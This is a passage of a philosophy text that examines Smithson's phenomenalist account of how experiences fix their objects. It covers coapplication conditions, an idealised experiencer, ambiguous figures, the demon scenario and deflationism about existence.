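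*The Phenomenal Construction of Ordinary Objects* (Smithson, 2025) offers an account of what fixes the object of an experience. It begins by considering the word "that". Suppose someone points towards a kangaroo and says, "Let 'Klut' be the name of that, whatever it turns out to be." They might discover by walking closer that Klut is a statue. But no investigation could show them whether Klut is a kangaroo, the collection of cells that make it up, or a momentary slice of the kangaroo's life, since whenever one of these is present, so are the others.

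Smithson takes his solution from the philosopher Amie Thomasson. A word's *application conditions* determine when it refers to something at all. "That kangaroo" and "that instantaneous slice of a kangaroo" have the same application conditions. To refer determinately, a word also needs *coapplication conditions*, which are rules for when a second use of it picks out the same thing as the first. Unlike "that instantaneous slice", "that kangaroo" can pick out the same thing five minutes later. Speakers follow these rules when they judge whether they are looking at the same thing again, even if they can't state them.

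Smithson's main example is a blue book lying in front of Anna. Her experience presents the book, the surface that faces her, and a private item that nobody else could be aware of. Nothing in her present view distinguishes the three, but they differ in which other experiences would count as presenting the same thing again. In the table, the private item is a book-shaped thing with several sides.

| Another experience | Same book? | Same facing surface? | Same private item? |
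|---|---|---|---|
| Anna turns the book over | Yes | No | Yes |
| A friend looks at the front cover | Yes | Yes | No |
| A friend looks at the back cover | Yes | No | No |

Each column gives a different rule for what "that" refers to, and Anna can adopt any of them. Choosing a rule settles which of the things in front of her she is talking about. As Smithson points out, it doesn't create a book or turn a surface into one.

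Smithson then claims that the rules can be stated entirely in terms of experiences. "Anna turns the book over" becomes "Anna has an experience as of turning the book over." The book exists while nobody is looking because, if Anna had an experience as of opening her eyes, she would have one as of a book. It is public because other people's experiences as of a book also count as presenting it. He allows that a physical world causes all these experiences, but the rules don't mention it.

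The rules for real objects are much more complicated, and Smithson doesn't try to write them out. Instead he imagines an idealised human subject with perfect memory and reasoning, who knows every experience that anyone has or would have. A device lets this subject reproduce any of those experiences, and so explore one person's possible views and then another's. When the subject finds a book among Anna's possible views and a matching one among her friend's, the subject judges "this is identical to this". Smithson's central claim is that a sentence such as "that is blue" is true if and only if the idealised subject would judge it true on this basis. Hallucinations don't refute the claim. If Anna hallucinates a book on the table, the subject also knows that her friend sees no book there and that Anna would feel nothing if she reached for it.

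On this account, nobody's judgement brings the book into existence. Smithson compares the subject to an imaginary physicist who knows every particular event in the history of the universe and picks out the patterns that look most like laws of nature. Some philosophers hold that the laws are those patterns, and they use the physicist to point to the patterns without describing them. Like Pelczar, Smithson makes objects depend on possible experiences without offering a translation.

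The account also suggests what makes Anna's experience one of a rabbit rather than a rabbit stage. The two share their application conditions but differ in their coapplication conditions, so her experience is of the rabbit if her rule for "that" lets her pick out the same thing tomorrow. But the linguist was already asking about sameness when she pointed to the ear and then to the foot. Quine would say that the "same" in Anna's rule might itself mean "is a stage of the same rabbit as". Smithson takes "same" at face value, as Gregory thinks everyone must at some point. So his account explains how Anna's "that" can be definite given what she means by "same", but it doesn't show that Quine was wrong about "same".

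### Would knowing every experience settle an ambiguous figure?

The idealised subject would have no difficulty with Ben's mug. The duck-like and rabbit-like experiences of the mug all present the same lines, so the subject would judge that they present one drawing.

A real animal in the mist and a wire cube are only slightly harder cases, because the subject also knows which closer looks and side views would tell the candidates apart. Experiences of the cube with the wrong corner in front would count for as little as hallucinations do.

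Smithson's claim doesn't seem to cover whether Ben's drawing is a drawing *of* a duck. He restricts it to sentences that use words like "that", together with logic and the words "cause" and "disposition". He leaves out properties that nobody can sense directly, such as being a statue, and being a picture of a duck seems to be one of these. He expects the facts about experience and the facts about particles, taken together, to determine which things have such properties. For Ben's drawing, the facts about experience might be enough, since they include what the artist was thinking while drawing. The subject would presumably conclude that the drawing in *Fliegende Blätter* was of both animals.

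It also matters whether the subject's knowledge already includes how Ben sees the figure. Smithson requires a description of the experiences purely in terms of what they are like, with no hidden claims about objects. If seeing the duck feels different from seeing the rabbit, as Macpherson argues, the subject's knowledge includes that difference. The subject doesn't need the word "duck" to describe it, because the device lets the subject have the experience. This avoids the circularity in the phenomenalist's attempt to define a duck-look. If the difference were only one of judgement, the subject's verdict on the mug would be the same, since the lines alone show that there is a single drawing.

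The circularity may return at another point. The idealised subject has to judge which experiences belong together as experiences of one object, and uses the ordinary human concept of an object to do so. Smithson accepts this and says that the pattern is whatever such a person would recognise. This is a reasonable way to identify a pattern, but it doesn't explain what an object is from facts about experience alone, because the subject must already know what an object is.

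### Does the presented item exist?

The most controversial part of Smithson's account is his view of existence. He asks us to suppose that a powerful demon causes all our experiences and that there is no physical world. He argues that when Anna seems to see a book in this scenario, she could still attend to the item presented to her, call it "that", and think truly that it looks darker than its background. So the item exists, and since it depends only on her experiences and other people's, it exists in our world too. Most philosophers would say instead that there are no books in the demon scenario and that Anna is aware of nothing when she seems to see one.

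Those who think that experience has only general content can resist the first step. On their view, Anna's experience in the demon's world would wrongly present there being a blue book-shaped thing, and her "that" would fail to refer. Smithson answers that this is unlike an ordinary failure of reference. Astronomers once used the name "Vulcan" for a planet they believed was closer to the sun than Mercury, and observations could show them that they were mistaken. If all actual and possible experiences were as Anna supposes, nothing she could observe would lead her to give up "that is presented to me". So she would never have a reason to withdraw the thought, but it doesn't follow that the thought is about anything, because an undetectable illusion would leave her just as confident.

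Smithson's second argument depends on deflationism, a general view about existence. On this view, anyone who understands the word "chair" can infer "there is a chair" from "there are particles arranged like a chair", and no deeper question remains. Smithson stipulates a similar rule for his use of "that", which allows one to infer "that exists" from "I have an experience as of a book". A critic will object that nobody can get an object out of a stipulation. Smithson would reply that the stipulation only settles what the word applies to. He doesn't try to prove deflationism, and readers who reject it can treat his conclusion as conditional on it.

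If rules are so easy to adopt, there may be far too many objects. We could adopt a rule on which "that" picks out the same thing when Anna looks at a bird and then at a book, and there would seem to be a "book-bird" that changes from a bird into a book. Smithson offers two responses without choosing between them. One is to accept that book-birds exist, although we never talk about them. The other is to say that what exists depends on a conceptual scheme, and that ours leaves out book-birds because they are of no use to us. On the second response, whether Anna sees a rabbit or a series of rabbit stages would depend partly on what people find it useful to talk about.

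Smithson also has to deny that ordinary books and trees are made of particles in the way most people suppose, because he thinks they are the things that experience presents. On his view, a book is in the same place as a group of particles only in the sense that the particles occupy the region of physical space that normally causes our experiences of the book's location. He accepts this because he thinks that colours and distances as we experience them don't match anything in physics. But a reader who is more confident that a rabbit is made of cells than that it is exactly as it looks will prefer to say that experience presents a physical rabbit imperfectly.
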